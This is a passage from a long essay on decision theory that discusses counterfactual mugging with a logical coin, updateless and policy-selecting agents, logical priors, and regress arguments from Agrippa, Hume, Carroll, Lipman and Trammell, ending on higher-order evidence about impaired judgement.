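Wei Dai's policy is $50 better in the version he assumed and $4,950 worse in Nesov's. An agent that doesn't know which version it is in should pay regardless of the result if it thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that Omega replaces results.

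Wei Dai later suggested how an agent might justify paying in Nesov's version. If its calculation returns "even", either the digit is even or the agent is a model whose program Omega has altered. It can't tell which, so it should act as if it didn't know the parity. This is the argument that you could be the predictor's model, applied to arithmetic. The agent can accept that the digit could not have been different while doubting that it knows the digit.

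The surgery is hard to define for an agent that has several ways to find the digit. If Omega misses one, the modelled agent gets "even" from some methods and "odd" from another, and can tell that something is wrong. Two agents that behave identically in every real situation could then get different payments because Omega recognised the calculation in one program but not the other. That seems unfair in a problem meant to test their choices.

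The conflict between the best policy and the finished calculation doesn't depend on Omega modelling an impossible case. One commenter described a version without one. At first, nobody, including Omega, can work out the digit. Omega estimates how likely the agent is to pay if the digit turns out to be even, and commits to giving the agent the prize with that probability if it turns out to be odd. At this stage the agent wants to be disposed to pay, but once everyone can calculate the digit, paying brings the agent nothing if the digit is even.

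*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) treats policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two separate ideas. The mugging shows why the separation is useful. The agent has to decide whether to choose by policy, and someone also has to specify what a policy would lead to if a digit of pi were different.

### Being updateless about arithmetic

Vladimir Slepnev asked in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) whether an agent should keep using its early probabilities for mathematical statements even after it has proved or refuted them. He was uneasy about the idea, because the agent would make sacrifices for the sake of worlds that it knows to be logically impossible. But he also gave an argument for it:

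1. An agent that can't yet work out the digit has to write a program that will face Omega in its place. The program will have enough computing power to find the digit, and the agent will receive the winnings.
2. The only thing the agent has to decide is whether the program pays when asked.
3. Making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
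4. An agent that thinks the parities equally likely should accept this bet. It will therefore write a program that pays even while holding a proof that the digit is even.

If the agent would refuse in the program's place, it is writing a program that decides differently than the agent would. An agent that wants its later decisions to match its earlier plans therefore seems to need a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements.

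The argument supports paying only if the agent could have made the choice while it was still ignorant. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* notes that an agent can be updateless about logic by using the logical probabilities it had when it went updateless. If Omega had already made its offer by then, the agent's later self-modification wouldn't justify paying. In the discussion of his essay, Slepnev thought a fixed logical prior was very likely the right answer for someone designing an agent, but that it was much harder to say what an agent already facing the problem should do.

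The prior also has to come from somewhere. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two 0.5s in the expected-value calculation come from. For a digit of pi, the 0.5s can only describe what some agent didn't know at some time. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt to build such a prior by giving each mathematical theory a "quality", the chance that it passes a randomly chosen test of consistency. A theory that wrongly states one distant digit could pass most of the tests. But the notes report a problem at the next step, when Omega has to evaluate what the agent would do if the digit were different.

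One reader of Slepnev's essay thought that if the digit is odd, there is no answer to what an agent would do after verifying that it was even, because an agent that checks it will find that it is odd. Omega could ask what would happen if the check malfunctioned, but the reader said this gets into "doubting your own mental faculties".

Another proposal compares the lengths of proofs. Suppose the digit is odd. Omega could then prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", because a conditional with a false first half is true whatever follows. A proof that relies on the digit being odd has to calculate the digit, which takes many steps. If the agent is simply programmed to pay, there is a much shorter proof that it pays, and Omega should believe the conditional with the shorter proof.

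A critic asked what happens if the digit's value has a very short proof. An agent might then be unable to give Omega an even shorter proof that it pays, and it isn't clear why it should lose the prize for that. Slepnev answered that a logical coin may need to be harder to work out than simple facts about the agent. Nobody commits in advance to paying if 1 equals 1, because anyone considering it can already see that they would be asked to pay. This seems right, but it makes the case for paying depend on how hard the calculation is for the agent.

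### Choosing after a limited amount of thought

In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski distinguishes cases by who benefits when an agent sets a calculation aside. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's whole calculation and learn whether box B is full before choosing. If the agent uses this knowledge, it takes both boxes whatever it finds. The predictor can foresee that and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000. If the agent decides to take one box without using the result, the predictor can foresee that too, and the agent gets $1,000,000. Demski calls such cases "all-upside" because the agent itself gains.

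Counterfactual mugging is a "mixed-upside" case. The agent that pays loses $100, and the gain goes to a possible version of itself that it no longer believes in. Whether this is a good trade depends entirely on the prior. Demski therefore thinks the two kinds of case may need different treatment, and an agent may have to compromise in the mixed ones.

He had described one compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its early probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for longer and feeds the later results into the policy. If the digit is too hard for the early stage to work out, the early probabilities favour paying, and the agent still pays after the later stage has found that the digit is even.

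The method works only if the early stage is long enough to produce sensible beliefs but too short to find the digit. If the agent hardly thinks, it won't understand the problem and may choose a policy more or less at random. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it doesn't say how long the early stage should be.

His example is a mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. He asks how many simple tests the agent should apply to the number before choosing. The decision can change more than once as the agent runs more tests. Suppose the number has 100 digits, and that Omega pays $10,000 if it is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. Paying is the better policy if the chance of a prime is above 1 in 101. About 1 in 230 numbers of this size is prime, so an agent that knows only the length should refuse. If the agent notices that the number is odd, the chance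 doubles to about 1 in 115, and it should still refuse. If it also checks that 3 doesn't divide the number, the chance rises to about 1 in 77, and it should pay. If it then finds a factor, it knows the number isn't prime, and paying looks like a loss again.

Slepnev found a further difficulty when he modelled the pi mugging with proofs of different lengths. The agent can find only short proofs. Medium-length proofs are enough for the predictor to work out everything the agent does, but only a long proof can settle whether the digit is even or odd. When the digit is odd, the predictor pays if she finds a medium-length proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays". For each choice, the agent looks for short proofs of what that choice would yield if the digit were even and what it would yield if the digit were odd. It then takes the choice with the higher total.

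1. The agent can prove that paying yields −$100 if the digit is even and $10,000 if it is odd, a total of $9,900.
2. Refusing could beat this only if the predictor still found a medium proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays".
3. If the agent refuses, there is also a medium proof that it refuses. Together, the two proofs would show that the digit is odd.
4. No medium proof can settle the parity, so refusing can't beat paying, and the agent pays.

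The agent reaches the right choice, but it can't follow this argument itself, because it has no proof that the digit is hard. As far as it can prove, there might be a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. In that case "if the digit is even, the agent pays" would be easy to prove about every agent, including those that refuse, and the predictor would reward them all. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove at least that medium-length proofs never contradict one another, which it can't do with short proofs. It pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused.

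An agent too weak to compute the digit therefore can't prove that the digit is hard to compute, so it can't prove that the digit belongs among the things to set aside. Demski replied that the agent could still guess this from experience or from assumptions used in cryptography. If it can't even guess, it is right to allow that the digit may be easy to compute. This answer works well for an agent that uses probabilities. Slepnev accepted that such an agent might quickly become confident that the digit is hard, and could spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a program to act for it. But Demski pointed out that the early beliefs used for this choice could be very bad.

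### Pretending not to know

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) suggests defining a choice from an imagined state of knowledge. If an agent knows everything about itself and its surroundings, only one choice is consistent with what it knows. To compare that choice with others, the agent has to imagine knowing less.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, an agent that sees the million in box B can infer that it will leave box A. Leong erases the agent's knowledge of its decision, and he also has to erase its observation of the full box, which would reveal that decision. Two consistent possibilities remain. Agents that leave box A get $1,000,000, and agents that take both boxes find box B empty and get $1,000. The agent can compare these without supposing anything impossible.

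Leong treats the five-and-ten problem the same way. An agent that knows it maximises its money can infer that it takes the $10, and then has trouble imagining taking the $5. Leong has the agent forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability. It can then work out the average payoff for each probability and choose the probability with the highest average. He suggests that methods such as the chicken rule are ways for the agent to act as though it had forgotten something.

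Knowing how much to erase can be hard. Leong adds a later choice to the transparent problem. After leaving box A, the agent chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, and after taking both boxes it chooses between $0 and $10 million. If the agent forgets how it makes decisions, it can no longer tell what either option in the first choice is worth, because some agents would turn down the $10 million. Leong proposes comparing policies that cover all three choices.

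With the logical coin, the agent would naturally erase the parity of the digit. It can be consistently ignorant of the digit, even though the digit could not consistently be odd. But if the agent still knows how to calculate pi, it can work out the parity again. If it forgets enough arithmetic to prevent this, it may be unable to work out that paying is worth $4,950. The safer approach is to remember the digit but leave it out of the comparison between policies. Once the agent has chosen a policy, it can look up that policy's action for an even digit.

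### The calculation that chooses the policy

To prefer paying, the agent has to recall Omega's rule, multiply 0.5 by $10,000, subtract $50, and see that the result is more than $0. Comparing policies is itself a calculation, and the agent can't set it aside the way it sets aside the digit.

A policy can specify what to do if the agent calculates that the digit is even and what to do if it calculates that the digit is odd. The agent can fill in both instructions without believing either result. If it tried to treat its comparison of policies the same way, it would need a rule such as "if the comparison favours paying, pay, and if it favours refusing, refuse". But it could also adopt the opposite rule, or one that ignores the comparison. To choose between these rules, it would have to rely on a second comparison, and it could treat that one as an input only by relying on a third.

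An agent can treat any particular result as an input to a policy, but it can't select a policy if it treats the reasoning it uses to select the policy the same way. According to one reply to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an agent following updateless decision theory similarly ignores what its observations imply about abstract facts and relies on its own "protected" power of inference.

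Whether an agent should set a calculation aside depends on what its result is used for in the present decision, not on which part of the mind produced it. The same skill at multiplication may produce both the digit and the $4,950, and the agent sets aside only the digit. In a different problem, it might set aside a calculation of expected value and use a digit of pi to choose its policy. The calculation it uses to choose a policy may still be wrong. If its method of multiplying is faulty, it will choose a bad policy.

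The same division limits what a predictor can fairly suppose. If Omega changes only the modelled agent's result for the digit, the modelled agent still compares policies as the actual agent does and chooses the same one, so the actual agent's choice determines what the modelled agent does. If Omega instead makes the modelled agent's comparison favour refusing, the modelled agent refuses whichever policy the actual agent chooses. Demski says in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* that an agent can't generally do well if Omega arbitrarily edits its brain.

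The line between the digit and the multiplication may seem arbitrary. In the prime-number case, two reasonable stopping points can lead to opposite choices, and Demski has no general rule for choosing where to stop. A reader of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggested adding an even earlier stage of thought to decide how to use the early stage. The agent would then have to rely on that stage, so the problem of deciding how to decide would move back a step without ending.

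The objection refutes any claim that there is one correct amount of thinking to do first, but it doesn't show that an agent could manage without drawing a line somewhere. Wherever the agent stops, some calculation chooses the policy, and later results are inputs to that policy.

It also makes less sense to treat a fact as a coin toss the more the agent's comparison of policies depends on that fact. Much of the agent's other reasoning would still hold if it were wrong about the 10,000th digit of pi, so Omega can suppose a different digit without changing the comparison. One commenter asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega used the number 0 in place of the digit, which would require supposing that 0 is odd. That would change a great deal of arithmetic, probably including the arithmetic the agent uses to compare policies.

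Whether the agent should pay also depends on how Omega picks the fact. In an exchange about *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Omega says that it would have paid out if the second prime number were 4. If Omega searches for false statements and promises prizes if they are true, no agent ever collects a prize, so the agent should refuse. But if Omega's process is as likely to pick true statements as false ones, the agent might sensibly pay this time, because the same policy wins on other occasions.

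### What it costs to ignore a result

An agent can do worse by setting aside a calculation that contains useful information. Suppose a mugging depends on a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Omega asks for $1 if the bit is 0, and pays $2 if it is 1 and the agent would have paid on 0. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Now suppose the agent can look at a hint that matches the bit 75 per cent of the time. If the hint is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If the hint is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so the agent should refuse. Each hint is equally likely, so using the hint is worth $0.625 on average, $0.125 more than always paying.

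This is correct only if Omega keeps the actual hint when it supposes that the bit is 0. If Omega also supposes that the hint is 0, a policy of paying only when the hint is 1 never wins the $2. The policy still costs $1 when the bit is 0 and the hint is 1, which happens one time in eight, so it loses $0.125 on average. The agent should therefore set aside only the information that the supposition changes, and use the rest. This rule is better than setting aside as much as possible, but the agent has to know what Omega changes.

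The cost grows if an agent never updates. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines Omega returning every week with the same offer about the same coin toss, or the same digit of pi. If the prior makes the first payment worthwhile, it makes every later payment worthwhile too, so an updateless agent pays $100 a week forever. Many people who would pay once will doubt that they should still pay after a hundred weeks.

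Demski also describes an agent whose prior gives a 50 per cent chance to living in Lizard World, where the lizards greatly reward agents whose policy is to update on what they observe. The agent actually lives on Earth, where it meets Omega. If the lizards' reward is large enough, an updateless agent will refuse to pay Omega because the lizards would reward that policy, even though it has long known that it isn't in their world. An agent that has to learn about unfamiliar surroundings must give some probability to many strange worlds, and any of them could interfere with its choices in this way.

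Demski considers a requirement he calls "Eventual Learning". The agent still chooses policies from a prior, but the prior gradually takes in what the agent has observed, so it eventually includes any given observation. Such an agent might pay Omega for a while and then stop. Demski uses the requirement to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn, but he doesn't claim that every rational agent has to meet it.

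Slepnev's argument about writing a program seems to count against any such compromise, because an agent that expects to update later has a reason to build a successor that won't. Demski answers that this is convincing only if the agent trusts its prior. An agent may realise that its early beliefs were poor and its later self will know better in ways it can't yet spell out. In his example, designers want a machine to act on human beliefs but can't tell which of two candidate priors captures those beliefs. They would want the machine to find out and then use the right one, rather than give both equal weight for ever.

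In Demski's essay, his interlocutor objects that updating makes an agent want to modify itself. Demski replies that he knows of no theorem showing that updateless agents avoid this. He and colleagues sketched such theorems in 2025, but an agent with a bad prior could meet all the theorems' assumptions.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a narrower exception for agents that haven't thought of every possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had missed, it adds that possibility to its prior and reconsiders its policy from the revised prior. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the wider aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

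These proposals would let an agent stop obeying imaginary lizards and still pay Omega when it first meets a logical coin. But the agent would also have to decide how to interpret its finding that the digit is even. It could treat the finding as information about the coin, set it aside, and pay. Or it could conclude that its prior was wrong to treat odd and even as equally likely, change the prior, and refuse.

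## Three ways that doubting one's reasoning can go on for ever

An agent that isn't sure whether to revise its prior about a digit of pi has to settle the matter with another judgement, which it can also doubt. An agent that doubts every thought may want to check how reliable each judgement is before relying on it, to justify each rule of inference before using it, or to work out how long to think before it starts thinking. Each demand leads to a regress, in which every step calls for another, but the regresses have different causes and stop in different ways.

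### Agrippa's trilemma

*Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) illustrates the general pattern with someone who believes that there is a poisonous snake under the bed. A neighbour has said that one escaped from the zoo. The neighbour read this in a text message from the police, who heard it from the director of the zoo, who heard it from the curator of the reptile house. If a reason is good only when another good reason supports it, the believer can give reasons for ever, stop at a reason that has no further support, or argue in a circle by eventually citing the original belief. Philosophers call these three options Agrippa's trilemma, after a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the first century AD.

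Sextus Empiricus, who recorded the argument about a century later, rejected all three. An endless chain has no point where justification begins. A stop is arbitrary, because giving a reason for stopping there would continue the chain. A circle relies on what is in doubt. Sextus recommended suspending judgement, which he thought would bring peace of mind. The sceptic could still act on appearances and custom, and so could take the neighbour's word about the snake without claiming to know anything.

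Later philosophers have defended each option. Foundationalists follow Aristotle in accepting that some beliefs need no support from others. Coherentists think beliefs support one another as a system, a more sophisticated version of the circle. Infinitists accept the endless chain, and Peter Klein, who revived the position around 2000, argues that only such a chain avoids both circularity and arbitrariness.

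### Checking every judgement

David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that repeatedly checking one's judgements would eventually destroy all belief. He begins with arithmetic. Its rules are certain, but people misapply them, so anyone who adds a column of figures should also consider how often they have got such sums right. A long sum is made up of short ones, and nobody can find the exact length at which certainty turns into probability, so Hume concludes that even the simplest sum is only probable.

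The estimate of one's own record is also a judgement by the same fallible mind, so it needs a check, and that check needs another. Hume thinks that each new doubt weakens the original belief further, until the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

Hume gives no figures, but he seems to multiply the agent's confidence by a fraction at each check. If each check leaves the agent with 99 per cent of its previous confidence, it has about half its original confidence after 69 checks and about 0.7 per cent (0.99⁵⁰⁰) after 500.

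This figure makes more sense as the share of the original evidence that still counts. It can't be the probability that the belief is true, because Hume describes the end point as a suspense of judgement. The agent with the old calculator was 99 per cent sure that the formula Q was even. If its probability for "even" fell to 0.7 per cent, it would have to be 99.3 per cent sure that Q was odd. If its original evidence lost nearly all its weight instead, the agent would go back to thinking the two parities equally likely.

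Even on that reading, Hume's argument works only if the losses don't shrink too quickly. His claim that nothing finite can survive endless reductions is false. If the first check lowers confidence by half a percentage point, the next by a quarter, the next by an eighth, and so on, all the checks together never lower it by more than one point.

The stronger, standard objection is that doubt about a judgement need not lower confidence in it at all. An agent that puts its reliability at 99 per cent may be underrating itself. If it thinks its true reliability is equally likely to be 98 or 100 per cent, the average is still 99 per cent, and it should use that figure for its next answer.

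The agent should lower its confidence if it has some reason to think that it overrates itself. It may often have such a reason when its estimate is near 100 per cent, since an estimate of 99 per cent can be at most one point too low but many points too high. If the agent thinks its reliability is equally likely to be 99 or 95 per cent, it should use 97. The mere fact that 97 is also an estimate gives it no reason to subtract again. The agent can always check its reasoning once more, but each check should lower its confidence only if there is some evidence of error.

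Hume expected people to keep their beliefs. He says that after the first couple of checks the thinking becomes strained and unnatural, and loses its influence on what people believe. He uses the argument to support his view that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning, since a belief that consisted only of reasoning would not survive it. His explanation of why people stop checking is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't show whether they ought to stop. If the multiplication were right, an agent that never tired of checking would end up without any beliefs.

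Hume also rejects a quick reply to the sceptic. The reply is that the sceptic's argument is itself reasoning, so reason has some authority if the argument is strong, and we can ignore the argument if it is weak. Hume answers that reason and the argument against it would weaken each other step by step until neither was left. An agent that doubts all its reasoning has the same problem, because the doubt is part of its reasoning, and losing its grounds for the doubt doesn't restore its grounds for anything else.

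### Endless chains that keep their probability

Multiplying by 0.99 at each step also assumes that a claim has no chance of being true when the claim supporting it is false. Atkinson and Peijnenburg treat reasons as a matter of probability, and a claim's probability has to include the cases in which it is true even though the supporting claim is false.

Suppose that each claim in a chain has probability 0.99 if the next claim is true and 0.04 if the next claim is false. If the next claim has probability *p*, this one has probability

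0.99*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*) = 0.04 + 0.95*p*.

In an endless chain of such claims, the probability is stable when *p* = 0.04 + 0.95*p*, which gives *p* = 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. A finite chain gets closer to the same value as it grows, whatever the agent assumes about its last claim:

| Links in the chain | If the last claim is certainly true | If the last claim is certainly false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.040 |
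| 10 | 0.920 | 0.321 |
| 50 | 0.815 | 0.738 |
| 100 | 0.801 | 0.795 |

Each extra link multiplies the influence of the last claim by 0.95. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations", because a foundation matters less as the chain above it gets longer.

If the second number were 0, the equation would be *p* = 0.99*p*, and its only solution is 0. This is Hume's multiplication, in which each link removes 1 per cent of the probability and restores none. If the second number is above 0, each link also restores some probability, so the gains and losses balance at a value above 0. That value may still be small, and with 0.001 in place of 0.04 it is 0.001/0.011, or about 9 per cent. With 0.99 as the first number, the chain settles above one half only if the second number is above 0.01.

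The second number can be large for an agent's judgements about itself. If the agent's method for finding the parity of Q is broken, its answer may still be right half the time. If the second number is 0.5 at every link, the chain settles at 0.5/0.51, or about 98 per cent.

So a claim supported by an endless chain can still have a high, definite probability, and an agent can find that probability with one line of algebra instead of going through the chain. But the algebra doesn't justify the 0.99 and the 0.04. Those are further beliefs, and an agent can't settle doubts about them by adding links. Somebody else could invent an endless chain with the same two numbers for the opposite claim, which would also come out at 0.8. A claim and its opposite can't both have a probability of 0.8, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong, and the algebra doesn't identify which.

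Bertrand Russell raised a similar difficulty for coherentism. Bishop Stubbs died in his bed, but the statement that he was hanged for murder could fit into a perfectly coherent story. Atkinson and Peijnenburg, who don't set out to defend infinitism as such, accept that reasons have to make contact with the world somewhere. In a long chain, this contact has to come mainly through the conditional probabilities, because the last claim has almost no effect. An endless chain of reasons is therefore less hopeless than Sextus thought, but an agent that uses one still relies on two numbers that the chain doesn't support.

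### The Tortoise's demand for another premise

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), describes a regress that begins although nobody doubts the premises. Achilles has written three statements from Euclid in his notebook:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

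The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not yet the conditional C, "if A and B are true, Z must be true". It challenges Achilles to force it by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it agrees once he has written C down. But it can still ask why it should accept Z given A, B and C, so Achilles has to add D, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise accepts D too, and then wants E. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise thinks he has reached step one thousand and one, with several million to come.

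The Tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles gives it but never draws the conclusion. A and B would have been enough if it were willing to infer. If it isn't, adding C can't help, because getting from C to Z also takes an inference.

Carroll's dialogue received no replies in his lifetime but is now a classic in the philosophy of logic (Abeles and Moktefi 2017, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*). Its usual lesson, as given in Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox*, is that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. The rule here is modus ponens, which lets someone who accepts "if P then Q" and P conclude Q. Adding the rule to the premises gives a person one more statement to accept, but doesn't make them apply it. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who said that learning to infer "is learning to do something". Winch thought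 this was true of every human activity that follows rules, because people can't fully capture how to apply their rules by adding more rules.

Anyone who insists on turning each rule into a premise before using it faces a real regress, which stops as soon as they draw an inference. An agent can still write down any rule and examine it, but it will use some rule to do so. Similarly, designers could let the machine that acts only on proofs rely on its proofs without a further premise. The agent that compares policies for a logical coin also has to act on its comparison at some point, because accepting "if paying has the highest expected value, I should pay" is not the same as paying.

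None of the three options in Agrippa's trilemma would help the Tortoise, because each is a way of arranging reasons, and the Tortoise already accepts every reason it has. It could still refuse to draw a conclusion from an endless list of premises, from a circle of them, or from two premises that it regarded as beyond doubt.

One online edition of Carroll's dialogue gives it a more sceptical reading, introducing it as an argument that no logical inference can be justified. This would follow only if justifying an inference always meant accepting another premise first, as the Tortoise assumes.

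But the usual lesson doesn't show which rules are good. Suppose someone reasons that numbers ending in 6 are even, that Q is even, and that Q therefore ends in 6. If we object, they can correctly reply that everyone has to use some rule without first adding it as a premise, but their rule is still bad. Philosophers also continue to debate the problem. Fandom reports that Isashiki Takahiro reviewed the existing solutions in 1999, concluded that all of them failed, and then proposed another.

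### Thinking about how long to think

An agent that reasons well and trusts its rules can still fail to act if it tries to choose the best amount of deliberation in advance. The economist Barton Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) opens with Leonard Savage's remark that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. The agent can try to avoid this waste by counting thinking among the costs of a decision, but it then has to work out how much thinking is worthwhile, which takes more thinking.

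In Lipman's example, an agent can take $100 or a sum that depends on a complicated function. The sum might be nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and $200 if it isn't. Only about one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime, so an agent that knows this expects about $199.83 from the second option. A perfect test would change the agent's choice only if the number were prime, and the agent would then gain $100. The test is therefore worth about 9 cents, and if it costs more than that, the agent should take the second option without testing.

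The agent had to do a calculation to find this out, and it could first have asked whether that calculation was worth doing. It might also not know how hard the test is. It could buy a book of algorithms to find out, but then it would have to decide how much effort to put into choosing the book.

Lipman represents the agent's ignorance of arithmetic by letting it treat impossible states as possible. Before the test, it gives some probability to the number being prime and some to the number not being prime, although one of these is arithmetically impossible. Computing eliminates the impossible state. He then builds the agent's options in levels. Level 0 contains the actions, and level 1 adds every procedure for finding out more about which action is best. The agent may also be unsure about these procedures, for instance about how much effort they take, so level 2 adds procedures for learning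 about them, and so on. He looks for a fixed point, a set of options that includes every available way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options in the set, so that another level would add nothing.

Going through levels 0, 1, 2 and so on doesn't generally reach a fixed point. A procedure at a finite level can deal only with uncertainty from the levels below it. Once all the finite levels are in place, a new procedure becomes possible that belongs to none of them, because it does a computation about the uncertainty at level 0, then level 1, then level 2, without end.

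Lipman shows that the finite levels are enough if the number of steps in a procedure is bounded, each computation has finitely many possible results, and each computation draws on no more than a fixed finite number of levels. They would also be enough if the agent stopped being uncertain about anything new after some level, but he considers this assumption far too strong for an agent with limited rationality.

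Without these restrictions, Lipman goes beyond the finite levels. He combines them all into one further level, adds the procedures that this makes possible, and continues through the transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to count past an infinite series. A long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point if two conditions hold. There must be some limit, possibly a very large infinite one, on how many levels of uncertainty a single computation can use, and the agent's view of its existing options must stay the same when Lipman adds new ones. If a computation could depend on the states in any way at all, there would always be more procedures than the states could describe, and no fixed point would exist.

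Lipman assumes that, at the fixed point, the agent takes whichever option it perceives as best. An economist can therefore consistently describe someone who reasons imperfectly but chooses the procedure that seems best to them. This solves the economist's problem, but not the agent's. The economist works through the levels while building the model, and the proof shows that a suitable set of options exists without showing how to construct it. The agent's perceptions can also be badly wrong. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure, so some uncertainty always remains.

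### Being unsure how to handle being unsure

An agent may also be unsure which decision theory is correct. It could use a second theory to decide how to act despite that doubt, but it can doubt the second theory as well. Philip Trammell has proposed a fixed-point solution to this regress, in which the successive levels narrow down the value of each act.

Suppose that an act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and that the agent thinks two theories equally likely to be correct. One values an act at its average outcome. The other is more cautious and takes the midpoint between the average and the worst outcome. They value the act at 0.5 and 0.25. The agent then treats these two values as the possible outcomes and applies both theories again, as many times as it likes:

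| Level | Averaging theory | Cautious theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.34375 | 0.328125 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The theories don't quite agree at any finite level. If the alternative is worth exactly 1/3, averaging always favours the uncertain act and caution always favours the alternative. But the agent can prove what the limit is without going through infinitely many levels, and conclude that the two acts are equally good.

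Trammell proves that the values converge in this way under these conditions:

- The agent gives positive probability to finitely many theories, and they measure value on a common scale.
- Each theory gives a value to every act, whatever the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
- Slight changes in the values that a theory starts from produce only slight changes in the values it gives.
- The same theory is correct at every level.
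- When the theories at some level disagree about an act, its final value lies strictly between the lowest and highest values they give.

If he lets the levels continue through the transfinite numbers, he no longer needs the condition about slight changes or the one about using the same theory throughout.

The condition that final values lie strictly in between excludes the theory that an act is only as good as its worst outcome. Suppose that, at every level, an agent gives 99 per cent probability to averaging and 1 per cent to this pessimistic theory. It considers an act that has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. The averaging theory values the act at 0.99 at the first level, 0.99² at the second and 0.99⁵⁰⁰ at the five-hundredth. The value keeps falling towards 0, rather than settling at a higher number, because the pessimistic theory contributes 0 every time.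 From level 917 onwards, even the averaging theory ranks the act below a guaranteed 0.0001. Trammell calls this result deeply counterintuitive. Hume seems to rely on the same repeated multiplication.

If the agent also gives some probability to the theory that an act is as good as its best outcome, the range of values never narrows. A few such theories don't stop the range from narrowing as long as levels without any of them keep recurring, but the agent has to be sure that those levels do recur.

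Trammell also assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the states. His theorems therefore don't cover the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, including the choice between one box and two in Newcomb's problem. He accepts that agents may rarely be certain that the conditions he needs hold. An agent that doubts them can't use the convergence result to settle the doubt, so his solution also relies on assumptions that the levels can't justify.

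In Agrippa's terms, an agent with a deadline can't deliberate for ever, and it can't use circular reasoning to make a procedure remove all doubt about itself. It has to stop somewhere without having shown that this was the best place to stop. One proposal is that it may stop once more deliberation about how to deliberate no longer clearly beats acting, but it still has to judge when that is. Lipman's agent can always choose the action that initially looks best, without computing anything. Sextus's sceptic also acted on appearances, without claiming that they were accurate. Similarly, an agent facing a logical coin could pay Omega because paying looks best after a minute's thought, without having shown that a minute was the right length of time.

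## Evidence that one's own judgement is impaired

Hume's repeated checks wear down an agent's confidence even when nothing suggests that it has made a mistake. Sometimes something does. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, describes Aisha, a pilot who wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials, gauges and maps together make one answer 99 per cent likely, but she has to do a complex calculation to find out which. She concludes that she has enough, and this is indeed what the evidence supports. Then she realises that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Suppose that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude get the right answer only 60 per cent of the time. (Schoenfield uses 50 per cent, which would make the calculation worthless.)

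Aisha's altitude is higher-order evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. Her altitude doesn't bear directly on how much fuel is in the tanks, and philosophers disagree about how she should respond to it.

On the calibrating view, her confidence should match how reliable she can expect her calculation to be, so she should be 60 per cent confident that she has enough fuel. This holds even if the altitude hasn't affected her, because she can't tell that it hasn't.

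On the steadfast view, Aisha should stay 99 per cent confident, because her mental state makes no difference to the fuel. Her confidence should follow what the gauges support, even if that differs from her first answer. If she had miscalculated and the gauges really pointed to a shortage, she would have to be 99 per cent confident of a shortage.

Schwarz explains why the steadfast view is hard to dismiss. If the hypothesis is that people rarely make mistakes with statistics, learning that you just made one is ordinary evidence against it. But if the hypothesis is about something else, it is hard to see how your mistakes could be relevant, since a correct conclusion is based on the data.

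People treat evidence that their own judgement is impaired as relevant when a lot depends on the answer. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines a medical resident who prescribes a treatment and then hears from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He becomes less confident and rechecks his thinking, although the patient's symptoms haven't changed.

### Setting the calculation aside

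Christensen's main example is a logic puzzle with two premises, that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. The person solving it clearly sees that Ferdinand is therefore not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that they put a drug in the solver's coffee. The drug makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, while they feel normal and insist that they are right.

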